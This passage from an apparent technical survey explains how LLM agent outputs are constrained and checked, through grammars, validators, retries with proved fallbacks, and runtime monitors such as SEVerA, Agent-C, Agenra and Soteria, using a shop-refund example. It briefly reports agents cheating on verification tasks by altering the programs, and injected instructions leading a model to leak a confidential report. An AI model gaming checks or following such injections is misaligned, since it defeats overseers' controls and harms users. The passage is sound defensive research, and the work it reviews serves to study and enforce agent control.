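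The refund example needs only the simplest of these methods. The customer's orders are in the database before the model starts, and the model can't create new ones. For each conversation, the scaffold looks up the orders and writes them into the grammar:

```
order  →  A17  |  B02
```

With JSON Schema, it would replace the pattern for order codes with an `enum` of the two codes. The number of possible answers falls from 259,997,405 to

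```
2 × 99,999 + 5 = 200,003 answers
```

Of these, 16,505 are acceptable, about one in 12. The model can no longer refund order C99 or another customer's order. The other 183,498 violate Q only because the amount is too high. The worst is `refund(A17, 99999)`, which would cost the shop 95,999 cents more than the order was worth.

The premises of the theorem by Zhang and colleagues apply here too. The list must be accurate, because if the scaffold looks up the wrong customer, the mask will enforce the wrong orders just as strictly. The list must also not be empty. If a customer had no orders, a scaffold that copied GPROJ's fallback would accept any order code, and the customer could get a refund for somebody else's order. The scaffold should instead remove the refund rule from that customer's grammar, which leaves the four escalations and `close`.

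The shop could also put the amounts into the grammar, with one rule for refunds of up to 4,000 cents on A17 and another for up to 12,500 on B02. That would leave exactly the 16,505 acceptable answers. But the grammar's limits would be set when the model started writing, and a refund made by hand after that would put them out of date. A validator can read the current limit just before the payment, so the shop needs that check even if the grammar limits the amounts.

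## Checking the finished answer: parsers, retries and proved fallbacks

The shop's validator runs after the model has finished writing and before the scaffold pays. It takes the answer as a string, along with a list of the customer's orders and their values, and returns either a typed value or an error:

```
check(text, orders)
    if text has none of the three forms    return Error("unreadable")
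    if text is refund(o, a)
        if o is not in orders              return Error("not this customer's order")
        if a < 1 or a > value of o         return Error("amount out of range")
        return Refund(o, a)
    if text is escalate(r)                 return Escalate(r)
    return Close
```

A type determines what a program may do with a value. A string can contain any text, whereas a `Refund` contains only an order and an amount.

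*Validation and business rules* (2023) defines validation as a pure function that decides whether data is acceptable. A pure function's result depends only on its arguments, so `check` takes the list of orders as an argument. If `check` looked up the orders itself, the same text could pass once and fail a minute later, and a proof about `check` would have to describe the database too.

### Keeping the value and discarding the string

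A validator could also return just yes or no, and the scaffold would keep using the original string. Alexis King (2019) argues against this in *Parse, don't validate* by comparing two functions that check that a list isn't empty. `validateNonEmpty` returns nothing if the list passes, while `parseNonEmpty` returns the list with a new type, `NonEmpty`.

After `validateNonEmpty`, the list still has its old type, so code that takes the first element must either test for an empty list again or declare that the list can't be empty. If somebody later deletes the check, the program still compiles, even though the list can now be empty. Deleting the check from `parseNonEmpty` means the function can no longer return a `NonEmpty`, so code that needs one stops compiling. King calls `parseNonEmpty` a parser, meaning any function that turns less structured input into more structured output and can fail.

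In the shop's scaffold, the function `pay` would accept only a `Refund`. If the nightly job that finds refunds in old transcripts also uses `pay`, it won't compile until it calls `check`. The type system therefore helps ensure that code using `pay` checks every answer, but a job that contacts the payment service directly can still skip the check.

The compiler doesn't prove that the amount is in range. King concedes that some rules, such as limits on an integer, are impractical to build into a type in Haskell, the language of the examples. King recommends hiding the constructor, so that the compiler lets only the module with the check create a `Refund`. A reviewer then only has to inspect that module to confirm that the amounts are in range. Dafny can go further because its types can include a condition, which the verifier proves wherever the program creates a value of that type.

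An unchecked cast loses the guarantee because it tells the compiler to treat a value as having a certain type without testing it. In TypeScript, `JSON.parse(text) as Refund` compiles regardless of what the text contains. A Python tip, also called *Parse, don't validate*, defines an `Email` type and shows that a type checker rejects an ordinary string where a function requires an `Email`. But any other part of the program can write `Email("not an address")`, and the type checker will accept it because the type itself runs no test. Such a cast works like Dafny's `assume`, except that it produces no warning.

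Parsing the string a second time also loses the guarantee. Suppose the shop uses JSON and the model returns

```
{"kind": "refund", "order": "A17", "amount": 4000, "amount": 12500}
```

JSON libraries differ in how they treat a repeated key. If the validator's library keeps the first amount and the payment code's library keeps the last, the validator approves 4,000 cents and the shop pays 12,500. This can't happen if the validator passes on a `Refund` and the scaffold discards the string.

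King also warns against mixing checks with actions, which security researchers call shotgun parsing. Suppose the shop lets the model put several refunds in one answer, and S checks each refund just before paying it. If the second refund names order C99, S has already paid the first, even though it should have rejected the whole answer. King recommends parsing all of the input before acting on any of it.

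### Retrying after a failed check

When the check fails, the scaffold can ask the model again. If each try passes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all K tries fail is

```
(1 − p)^K
```

and the average number of model calls is (1 − (1 − p)^K) / p. For K = 3, this gives:

| p | All three tries fail | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 1.11 |
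| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 2.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |

Tries are often not independent, because some conversations are harder than others. Suppose nine in ten conversations always produce an acceptable answer and one in ten never does. On average p is still 0.9, but a tenth of the conversations fail however many times the scaffold retries. Retrying with the same prompt is also pointless if the software always picks the most probable token, because the model will give the same answer, apart from differences caused by rounding in the hardware.

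Under the arbitrary-output model, p may be zero. An attacker's message could bring it close to zero in the conversation where the check matters, so a proof can't rely on any particular value of p. Retrying without a limit doesn't help, because although the loop never passes a bad answer to S, it never finishes if p is zero. With a limit, the program has to do something after the last failed try, and the proof depends on what it does.

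### Guarded model calls in SEVerA

SEVerA, which Banerjee and colleagues first published in March 2026, builds whole agents around calls with a proved fallback. A planner, itself a language model, writes the agent as a Dafny program that calls other models. The program may not call a model directly. It has to use a guarded call, for which the planner supplies:

- a contract, with one condition on the inputs and another on the output;
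- a program that writes the prompt;
- a program that extracts the answer from the model's raw text;
- a fallback that uses no model and always satisfies the contract.

SEVerA then generates this loop:

```
guarded(x)
    err := ""
    repeat K times
        y := extract(model(prompt(x, err)))
        if check(x, y)    return y
        err := the parts of the contract that y breaks
    return fallback(x, y)
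```

K is 5 in the experiments. The contract is a formula in first-order logic without quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). It can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not" and call library functions such as a parser, so a program can evaluate it on any concrete answer. "The result parses" is a possible contract, but "the result computes the same value as the original for every input" is not, because no program could try every input. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the generated check accepts an answer exactly when the answer satisfies the contract.

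The output of a guarded call has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it satisfies the contract. This holds for any model weights, so fine-tuning can't break it. When verifying the rest of the agent, Dafny can treat the guarded call like any other function with a contract.

In the program `if F(y) then S else H`, the fallback H runs instead of S. SEVerA's fallback supplies a value for S to run on. In the shop example, it could return `escalate(other)`, which is one of the acceptable answers. This makes S simpler, but S can't distinguish an `escalate(other)` produced by the model from one supplied by the fallback after five failed attempts, so the guarded call should record which one produced it.

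### Example: clamping a number

In one of the experiments, SEVerA looks for a formula that fits noisy measurements. The true function is the square root of 1.23x for positive x. The user doesn't know this but does know two lower bounds, which form the specification for x ≥ 0:

```
f(x) ≥ x^0.8    if x ≤ 1
f(x) ≥ √x       if x ≥ 1
```

The planner defines a guarded call `boundedParam(l, u)`, which gets a number from a small neural network. Its contract requires l ≤ u and promises a result between l and u. The fallback clamps the network's last output y to the permitted range:

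```
min(max(l, y), u)
```

With limits of 1.0 and 1.5, an output of 1.2 passes the check. If the network keeps producing 1.9, the fallback returns 1.5, and if it keeps producing 0.3, the fallback returns 1.0. The condition l ≤ u is necessary because no number can be both at least 2 and at most 1, for example.

One candidate program for f(x) returns ax + b, where a and b come from `boundedParam(0, 1)`. The verifier rejects it because a and b could both be 0. Then f(1) would be 0, but the specification requires it to be at least 1.

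Another candidate program takes a from `boundedParam(1.0, 1.5)` and d from `boundedParam(0.5, 0.8)`, and returns a·x^d. Lowering the exponent raises the power when x is between 0 and 1, so x^d is at least x^0.8 there, while for x above 1 the power rises with the exponent, so x^d is at least x^0.5, the square root of x. Multiplying by a, which is at least 1, can't make the result smaller. The program therefore meets the specification for every a and d that the guarded calls can return, and the verifier accepts it before the networks are trained. Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of about 1.109 and 0.5.

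Clamping works well for a parameter that training will adjust, but it would be a poor fallback for refunds. If the model mixes up the two orders and answers `refund(A17, 12500)`, clamping turns this into `refund(A17, 4000)`. Q holds, but the shop refunds the wrong order and no error appears.

### Example: annotating a program

In another experiment, the agent receives a Dafny program with a specification that the verifier can't yet prove. The agent has to add annotations such as loop invariants, conditions that hold before every pass through a loop. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier findings that agents cheat at this task by changing the program itself, for example a variable's initial value, so that it becomes easier to verify. The contract forbids this:

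```
parse(result)  and  noDiff(original, result)
```

`noDiff` compares the syntax trees of the two programs and ignores annotations. If all five tries fail, the fallback returns the original program unchanged.

To prove that this fallback satisfies the contract, the verifier needs the fact that a program doesn't differ from itself. It can't derive this because it has no access to the code of `noDiff`, so the user supplies an axiom, a statement that the verifier accepts without proof:

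```
for every x:  parse(x) implies noDiff(x, x)
```

The finished agent works in up to five rounds. In each round, it prompts the model for annotations, runs `noDiff` and the Dafny verifier on the result, and chooses the next prompt based on which of them reported an error. It also keeps the best version so far, starting with the original. The loop invariant is that this version can differ from the original only in its annotations, so the agent satisfies the contract even if it runs out of rounds.

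SEVerA treats successful verification of the annotated program as a reward that the agent tries to increase, but doesn't guarantee it. If the contract required successful verification, the fallback would have to find the missing annotations without a model, which is the entire task.

### The soundness theorem and its premises

Let Φ be the user's condition on the inputs and Ψ the condition on the output. The soundness theorem states that if SEVerA returns an agent f, then

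```
the axioms imply:  for every input x,  Φ(x) implies Ψ(x, f(x))
```

whatever the weights of the models inside f. It doesn't promise that SEVerA will find an agent. In the experiments with formulas, SEVerA found one for 33 of 35 problems.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are true and that every library function satisfies its contract, has no side effects and terminates. SEVerA doesn't verify these assumptions. It also relies on Dafny to correctly translate the verified program into the Python code that runs.

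These assumptions can fail in small ways. Under the contract for the square root function, the result multiplied by itself is exactly x, but with ordinary floating-point numbers, squaring the computed root of 2 gives 2.0000000000000004. In the main text, the axiom about `noDiff` covers only programs that parse, but in an appendix it covers all strings. If the real `noDiff` rejects every text that doesn't parse, the appendix version is false.

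In the customer-service experiments, the fallback transfers the customer to a human. Under an axiom, this complies with the policy after any sequence of earlier actions, so the user is responsible for the fallback's compliance and the verifier doesn't check it. The published agent's prompt tells the model to transfer customers only after genuinely attempting the required actions, but the formal policy can't include that rule because the axiom allows a transfer at any time.

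### Results

Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with single model calls and with existing systems on several sets of tasks. HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench contain programs to annotate. In GSM-Symbolic, the model has to write a formula that solves a school mathematics problem. The retail and airline tasks come from τ²-bench. The existing systems were an agent built for DafnyBench, the constrained decoder CRANE, and Agent-C, which checks tool calls against a formal policy. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the Dafny tasks and the much smaller Qwen3-8B for the others. All figures are percentages of tasks.

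| Tasks | Solved: single call | Solved: existing system | Solved: SEVerA | SEVerA answers from the fallback | Solved: fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 | 86.9 | 97.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| DafnyBench | 68.7 | 81.6 | 89.1 | 7.9 | 29.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3 | 44.7 | 66.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 11.3 | 42.2 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| τ²-bench airline | 13.2 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 21.6 | 5.4 |

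SEVerA broke no constraints in any of these tests. Single calls broke them in 8.1 percent of the HumanEvalDafny tasks and 68.4 percent of the airline tasks.

DafnyBench provides the strongest evidence that SEVerA performs better, because the test set has about 700 programs. The GSM-Symbolic comparison with CRANE is less even than it looks, because SEVerA reached 66.0 percent only after Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned for the task. Without fine-tuning, SEVerA scored 53.2 percent, a lead of about four problems on a test set of about 50.

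The airline test set has about 40 tasks, so SEVerA's lead over Agent-C with the same model is about five tasks. Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 47.3 percent, a figure that Banerjee and colleagues took from another paper. SEVerA beat that result by about two tasks, too few to show that a small model with SEVerA is better than a large one with Agent-C.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the specification, which rules out shortcuts and steers the planner towards better programs. When they removed the constraints, the share of solved tasks fell from 97.0 to 84.8 percent on HumanEvalDafny and from 52.6 to 44.7 percent on the airline tasks. This supports their explanation, but the planner no longer had the specification and the program no longer enforced it, so the test doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

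They also tested whether telling the model what was wrong with a rejected answer helps. On HumanEvalDafny, this feedback reduced the fallback's share of answers from 9.1 to 5.1 percent and increased the share of solved tasks from 88.8 to 97.0 percent.

The 9.1 percent figure also shows how misleading the retry formula can be. Single calls broke the contract in 8.1 percent of tasks, so if the tries were independent, five in a row would fail about 3.5 times in a million. The prompts differed between the two tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the model kept failing on the same programs.

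### When a guarantee means little

Every theorem about the annotation agent would still hold if someone replaced Claude with a program that always outputs the letter x. That agent would solve 29.3 percent of the tasks on DafnyBench, because some of the programs verify without further annotations. The shop's proof would likewise remain valid if the vendor updated the model and its answers no longer passed the check, but every refund would become an escalation. The shop would notice only if it monitored how often the fallback runs.

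SEVerA uses the fallback less often by rewarding the model during fine-tuning for answers that satisfy the contract. On GSM-Symbolic, this reward alone raised the share of solved tasks from 53.2 to only 55.3 percent. A reward for correct answers raised it to 61.7 percent, and the two rewards together raised it to 66.0 percent.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that adding a guard needn't lower the total reward. If a fallback exists and every acceptable output earns more than every unacceptable one, then for any model there is a guarded program that scores at least as well, because replacing an unacceptable output with the fallback's output always increases the reward. They say that the annotation task meets these conditions, but there a program that the agent has tampered with and an untouched program that fails to verify both earn zero, so the guard can't lower the reward but doesn't always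 increase it.

An answer can also satisfy a weak contract and still be wrong. The contract for GSM-Symbolic requires only that the formula parses, and its fallback is the formula `0`. Every answer satisfied the contract, but a third were wrong. If the planner makes the contract for a single guarded call too weak, the verifier can't prove the whole agent correct, and the planner has to try again. But no tool detects when the user's own specification is too weak.

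Some tasks have no safe default, because a fallback has to satisfy the contract for every valid input without using a model. Suppose the shop requires the scaffold to refund every valid claim immediately. Then `escalate(other)` no longer satisfies the contract, and the fallback would have to determine which claims are valid, the task the model was used for. Similarly, a program that uses a model to choose insulin doses can't fall back on a fixed dose, because no single dose is safe for every patient.

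Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a guarded call could raise an error for the surrounding program to handle, instead of using a fallback. The planner then doesn't need a default value, but the surrounding program still needs a safe action. Even handing the case to a human is safe only if someone is available and the case can wait.

### Validation compared with masking

A validator can enforce more properties than a mask because it only checks finished answers, for example by querying a database or running a compiler. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* found that even for ordinary JSON schemas, validation with retries covered more cases than some popular masking engines.

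A validator needs only the text of the answer, so it works with any model. The large providers now run constrained decoding on their own models, so Banerjee and colleagues go too far when they write that it is limited to open-source models because it changes the decoding step. But the providers' customers can't supply their own masks and can use only the part of JSON Schema that the provider supports.

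When an answer fails validation, the model has to write all of it again. This hardly matters for a refund answer of 20 tokens, but for a program of 10,000 tokens with p = 0.5 and up to three tries, the model writes 17,500 tokens on average. The scaffold also can't use any part of the answer until the model has finished. A mask prevents these failures but adds some work at every token. Retrying isn't always slower than masking. On GSM-Symbolic, SEVerA without fine-tuning, which retries, took 12.8 seconds per problem, while CRANE, which uses a mask, took 18.4.

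A rejected answer also contains information that a mask would hide. If the model answers `refund(C99, 500)`, the validator reports an unknown order. The customer may have mistyped the number, so the scaffold can ask them to check it. A mask that allows only A17 and B02 forces the model to pick one of them, and the scaffold gets no sign that anything is wrong.

Masking and retrying also lead to different probabilities. Suppose refunds are limited to 4,000 cents, and the model gives 50 percent to `refund(A17, 4000)`, 40 percent to `refund(A17, 40000)` and 10 percent to `escalate(damaged)`. If the scaffold retries until an answer passes, the two valid answers keep their five-to-one ratio, so the refund gets about 83 percent and the escalation about 17. A mask that enforces the limit acts only after the model has begun to write a refund. It blocks the extra zero, so the 40 percent of runs that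 would have ended in `refund(A17, 40000)` end in `refund(A17, 4000)` instead. The refund then gets 90 percent and the escalation stays at 10.

Telling the model why its answer failed can have a similar effect. If the scaffold reports that A17 is worth only 4,000 cents, a model that confused the two orders may answer `refund(A17, 4000)`. It would be better for the scaffold to return both orders with their values and ask the model to reconsider the whole case.

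A mask on every token also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. Banerjee and colleagues cite a proof that a language model restricted in this way can solve only the problems that a certain simple class of circuits can solve. SEVerA lets the model reason freely and checks only the extracted answer. The large providers' masks also avoid the problem because they apply only to the final answer.

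### Limiting the refund to the order's value

When the grammar lists the customer's orders, 200,003 answers remain. The validator also compares the amount with the order's value, which leaves exactly the acceptable answers:

```
4,000 + 12,500 + 5 = 16,505 answers
```

Q now holds for every refund, because S pays only when it receives a `Refund`, and only `check` can create one. If three tries fail, the guarded call returns `escalate(other)`, and S pays nothing. The proof doesn't use the mask or the provider's promise, so a bug in the decoding engine can only make the fallback run more often. The proof assumes that the list of orders is correct and still up to date when S pays.

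A grammar could express the same limit, because any finite set of answers has a grammar, but it could only use the values as they were before the model started writing.

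## Checks that depend on earlier actions

The validator accepts `refund(A17, 4000)` because the customer owns A17 and the order was worth 4,000 cents. If the customer complains again an hour later and the model outputs the same call, the validator accepts it again, and the shop has paid 8,000 cents in total. Neither payment breaks Q, which limits each payment separately. The shop needs a stronger property, Q′, that the total paid on an order never exceeds the order's value.

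A check that is given only the current answer can't enforce Q′ without blocking legitimate refunds, because an answer that is right the first time is wrong when repeated. The 16,505 acceptable answers form 16,505² = 272,415,025 possible pairs of consecutive answers. In 86,133,250 of these pairs, nearly a third, the two refunds together exceed the value of an order.

### A stored balance

The scaffold therefore has to remember what it has already paid. For each order, it stores the amount that it may still refund, which starts at the order's value:

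```
reserve(o, a)
    if o is not in orders            return Error("not this customer's order")
    if a < 1 or a > remaining[o]     return Error("amount out of range")
    remaining[o] := remaining[o] − a
    return Ok
```

The scaffold calls `reserve` after `check` and pays only if the result is `Ok`. On the first refund of A17, `remaining` is 4,000, so the comparison succeeds and the balance drops to 0. The second refund, also for 4,000, exceeds that balance, so the fallback H takes over. Two partial refunds of 1,000 and 3,000 cents would both pass.

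The proof needs an invariant that holds before and after every step. Let `pending[o]` be the amount that the scaffold has reserved but not yet paid. Then

```
paid[o] + pending[o] + remaining[o] = value[o],   and no term is negative
```

Reserving moves an amount from `remaining` to `pending`, and paying moves it from `pending` to `paid`, so their sum never changes. The comparison in `reserve` keeps `remaining` from going below zero, so `paid[o]` is at most `value[o]`, which is Q′.

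The scaffold must reserve the money before it pays. If it paid first and crashed before updating the balance, it would restart with 4,000 cents still available and could pay them again. Reserving first can delay refunds, however. If the payment service doesn't respond, the scaffold has no confirmation that the money left, so it has to keep the amount reserved until someone finds out. Meanwhile, a customer may be waiting for a refund that never went through.

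The argument also assumes that nothing happens between the comparison and the subtraction. A model can request several tool calls in one response, and a customer can open two chats, so two refunds may run in parallel:

| Step | First call | Second call | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 4,000 and passes | | 4,000 |
| 2 | | reads 4,000 and passes | 4,000 |
| 3 | writes 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | | writes 0 | 0 |

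Both calls then pay. The stored balance is 0, as it should be after one full refund, so it gives no hint of the error. To prevent this, the comparison and the subtraction must happen as one indivisible step. The scaffold can hold a lock while `reserve` runs, or leave both operations to the database:

```
update orders set remaining = remaining - 4000
where id = 'A17' and remaining >= 4000
```

The database runs this statement for one caller at a time on a given row, and the scaffold pays only if the statement changed a row. A colleague who issues a refund by hand has to use the same statement, or the balance will be wrong.

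### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A monitor is code that watches a run action by action and can intervene before the next action takes effect. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable security policies* (2000) examined which policies such code can enforce if its only remedy is to stop the run. This is the earlier work behind the result about safety properties that Xiao and colleagues use. Such a policy has to meet two requirements:

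- One run must be enough to judge it. "The customer's surname never affects the refund" fails this test, because a violation shows only when somebody compares two runs.
- It must be a safety property, so nothing later in a run can repair a violation.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation becomes irreparable at some point in the run. Otherwise, some run would violate the policy even though every finite initial part of it could still continue into a permitted run. If the monitor stopped that run at any point, it would also cut short a permitted run that starts the same way. If it never stopped the run, the violation would go through. Q′ avoids this problem because the total exceeds the limit at one particular payment, and the monitor has to block only that payment.

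The rule "a confirmation message follows every refund" is different, because after a payment the message may still come. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied stronger monitors in *Edit automata* (2005). These monitors can also suppress an action or insert one that the program never requested, but they must leave permitted runs essentially unchanged. Without that condition, a monitor could replace every run with a harmless one and still count as enforcing the rule. In the shop, such a monitor could hold each payment back until the model has written the confirmation, or send a standard confirmation itself. Holding the payment back fails if the model needs its result, for example because the confirmation must quote the payment's reference number.

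Neither kind of monitor can add an action that the model didn't propose, because both can only stop the run or drop actions. Suppose a customer has a valid claim on A17 and the model keeps answering `close`. The model never proposes a refund, so the customer doesn't get one.

A mask could force the model to write a refund call, but the model would still choose which order to refund and how much. A monitor that inserts actions could pay the refund itself, but, like a fallback, it would have to determine which claims are valid. Adding a deadline doesn't help either. "The shop pays valid claims within 24 hours" is a safety property, since it is violated at a definite moment, when the deadline passes without payment. But stopping the program can't prevent that violation, because the deadline still passes.

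### Agent-C: asking a solver about the next call

A customer-service policy can have dozens of rules, and many of them concern the order of actions, such as "identify the customer before showing an order". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a monitor that lets developers write such rules in a small language. SEVerA uses Agent-C's checker in its customer-service experiments.

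Agent-C records a trace, the list of tool calls so far. Each entry contains the tool's name, its arguments, its output, and selected facts from the tools' data just before the call. The rule language has five predicates:

- `Forall`: every call to a tool meets a condition.
- `Exists`: at least one call to a tool meets a condition.
- `Before`: whenever a call to one tool meets a condition, a suitable call to another tool came earlier.
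- `After`: whenever a call to one tool meets a condition, a suitable call to another tool comes later.
- `Seq`: the trace contains a suitable call to one tool followed by a suitable call to another.

Rules can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". They can refer to outputs of earlier calls and, through functions that the tools' developers supply, to the data behind the tools.

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic over positions in the trace. For the shop, the rule that the customer must identify themselves before a refund becomes

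```
for every position t:
    if call t is refund(o, a)
    then there is a position t' < t where
         call t' is find_user(...) and its output is the owner of o
```

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the trace can satisfy the rules, either as it stands or after further calls. Suppose the model proposes `refund(A17, 4000)` as its first action. No call comes before the refund, and later calls can't change that, so the trace can't satisfy the rules and Agent-C rejects the call. If the model first calls `find_user` and the output is the owner of A17, the rules can be satisfied and Agent-C allows the refund. This check applies the idea of a viable prefix to tool calls instead of tokens.

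Under an `After` rule, such as one requiring the agent to close every file it opens, the trace remains acceptable while a file is open because the closing call may still come. When the model tries to end the run, Agent-C adds a special end event and runs the solver again. If a file is still open, the run ends in an error state. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without this error, a limit the theory predicts.

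Agent-C uses the verdict differently for open models and commercial services. With an open model, it generates the tool's name and then the arguments under a grammar, checks each argument's type, and runs the solver once the call is complete. If the call is rejected, Agent-C returns to the point before the name and lets the model try again, without reprocessing the prompt. Commercial services don't give customers this control, so Agent-C sends the prompt again. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error message for the model and performs no action. Agent-C allows a call only if the solver confirms that it is permitted, so a timeout blocks the call even if the call is good.

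None of the five predicates adds up amounts across calls, so the shop would have to supply a function that reads the stored balance. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data. That assumption fails when two of the shop's chats run at once, so the payment tool would still need its own atomic check.

### The evidence for 100 percent conformance

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, 115 from a shop and 50 from an airline. They compared it with AgentSpec, which checks calls against hand-written rules, and DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge whether a call follows the policy. The table gives the percentage of tasks without a policy violation and the percentage that the agent also completed.

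| Model and tasks | No guard | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 / 25.5 | 84.1 / 37.4 | 77.1 / 9.6 | 100 / 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 / 17.3 | 79.3 / 38.7 | 69.4 / 17.0 | 100 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 / 76.5 | – | – | 100 / 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 / 42.0 | – | – | 100 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 / 71.0 | – | – | 100 / 73.6 |
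| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 / 38.0 | – | – | 100 / 42.8 |

Two smaller Qwen3 models also reached 100 percent. In another 17 tasks for each domain, a simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 5 of the 17 shop tasks (29 percent). With Agent-C, no model did so in any of them.

The theorem already implies the 100 percent result for the encoded rules, so the experiment mainly tests whether the software works as designed. It provides little evidence about whether those rules capture the written policy. For example, some policies require the customer's explicit consent, and the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed` to record it in the trace. Since this is one of the agent's tools, the rule appears to establish only that the model reported consent.

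The completion figures are a better test of practical value. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed far more shop tasks than the alternatives but slightly fewer airline tasks than AgentSpec. The gains are small for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gained 1.5 points on the airline tasks, less than one task in 50.

With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Going back within a call saves much of the work of retrying. On the shop tasks with Qwen3-8B, each model call produced 359 tokens on average with going back and 600 with repeated prompting, and the agent completed 42.1 percent of tasks, compared with 36.5 percent.

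### Three designs from 2026

Agent-C does nearly all its work during the run. Three later systems divide the work between proof and monitoring in different ways. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) verifies the monitor. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a plan for each task. ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) checks the rules against one another.

| | Agenra | Soteria | ContrAgent |
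|---|---|---|---|
| Proved before the run | properties of the monitor's core; for some policy changes, that old workflows still run | that the plan follows the rules and can't get stuck, if verification succeeds | that the rules don't conflict |
| Checked during the run | permissions, remaining uses, approvals, where data came from | each call against its tool's contract and the trace | each call and result against temporal rules and counters |
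| Assumed about tools | they have only the effects that the developer declared | their results satisfy their contracts; the monitor tests this after each call | whatever each contract states as its assumption; the monitor tests the parts it can observe |

### Agenra: permissions that calls use up

Agenra's core is a program in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. The policy contains two lists of permissions, one for the user's task and one for the application. Each permission specifies an action and a resource, and may limit the action's arguments. It also has a quota, which is the number of times the agent may use it.

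For each call, the core searches both lists for the first matching permission with uses left. If it finds one in each, it deducts the uses, and then the surrounding Python program runs the tool. The core doesn't restore the uses if the call fails. A lock makes the next call wait until the core has processed the current result, so calls within one running instance can't interleave as the two refunds did. A reviewer can also approve one exact call, and the core uses up the approval before the tool runs. The agent can't issue this approval itself, unlike the consent record in Agent-C.

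The quotas limit the number of uses, not the total amount refunded. The shop could allow one refund on A17 of up to 4,000 cents. This would prevent the second payment, but it would also block a refund of 3,000 cents after one of 1,000. A quota of two would allow both partial refunds, but it would also allow two refunds of 4,000 cents.

Quotas also make policy changes risky. Suppose the first permission allows one refund on B02 and the second allows one on A17. If the shop extends the first permission to cover either order, a refund on A17 uses up that permission, and a later refund on B02 fails. The agent can also refund A17 twice, once under each permission. Shivakumar and colleagues use the same example with deletions instead of refunds.

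A better way of choosing which permission to use wouldn't always help. Suppose one single-use permission covers A or B, and another covers A or C. A call on A uses up one of them, which rules out a later call on either B or C, and there is no way to predict which the agent will need. Shivakumar and colleagues take this result from earlier work on digital-rights licences.

Agenra therefore tries to prove that a changed policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one permitted. In the main test, which used 51 changes that the researchers wrote themselves, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified policy can still be unsafe. In a task that sends a report, raising the quota for sending preserved every workflow but allowed a second message.

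When no certificate applies, Agenra can search all sequences up to a fixed length. For the report task, the search took 0.8 seconds for six events and 154 seconds for eight, so it is practical only for short workflows.

In a small test with live models, attackers' instructions led an unguarded Qwen model to send the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, as did a guard the researchers wrote by hand. The model completed only 5 of the 20 tasks with either guard or no guard, so blocking the harmful message didn't get the model back to its task.

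### Soteria: verifying a plan before acting

In Soteria, a language model first writes a plan as a graph, where each step calls a tool or branches on earlier results. Each tool has a contract for its inputs and output. Policy rules are formulas about the trace. For example, before the agent cancels a reservation, it must check whether the passenger has already flown.

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny and adds a log of calls that exists only for the proof. At the end of every path, Dafny must prove that the log satisfies every rule. If a path cancels a reservation without the check, the proof fails, and Soteria reports the violated rule to the planner. The planner can retry eight times. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

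The model that carries out the plan may depart from it, so a monitor checks every call against the contracts and the trace. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the model what it could do instead. If a tool's output breaks the tool's contract, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof relied on that contract.

Verifying a plan also covers required follow-up actions. Some of the test tasks require the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that only blocks calls can't make the agent read the file, but Dafny can prove that every successful path of the plan includes this step. The model still has to follow the plan. Soteria's strict mode blocks every departure from it but can't force the model to take the next step.

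He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks and found no violations. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with tasks in percent:

| Tasks | Completed without a guard | Of these, without violations | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without / with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 | $0.32 / $0.80 |
| Shop | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 | $0.37 / $0.64 |
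| Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | $0.97 / $0.43 |

The middle column gives the share of all tasks. On Toolathlon, which tests long tasks with files and documents, Soteria completed fewer tasks than the unguarded model but completed more of them without violations. The higher cost in the customer-service tasks comes from writing a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

The proof about the plan helped the agent find a permitted route, but the monitor guaranteed that it committed no violations. In a separate test on the airline tasks, adding verification to an unverified plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor to the version with verified plans and reusable sub-plans removed all the remaining violations.

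He and his colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is sensible, but it means the zero refers to rules they adjusted after seeing some of the agents' behaviour.

### ContrAgent: temporal contracts

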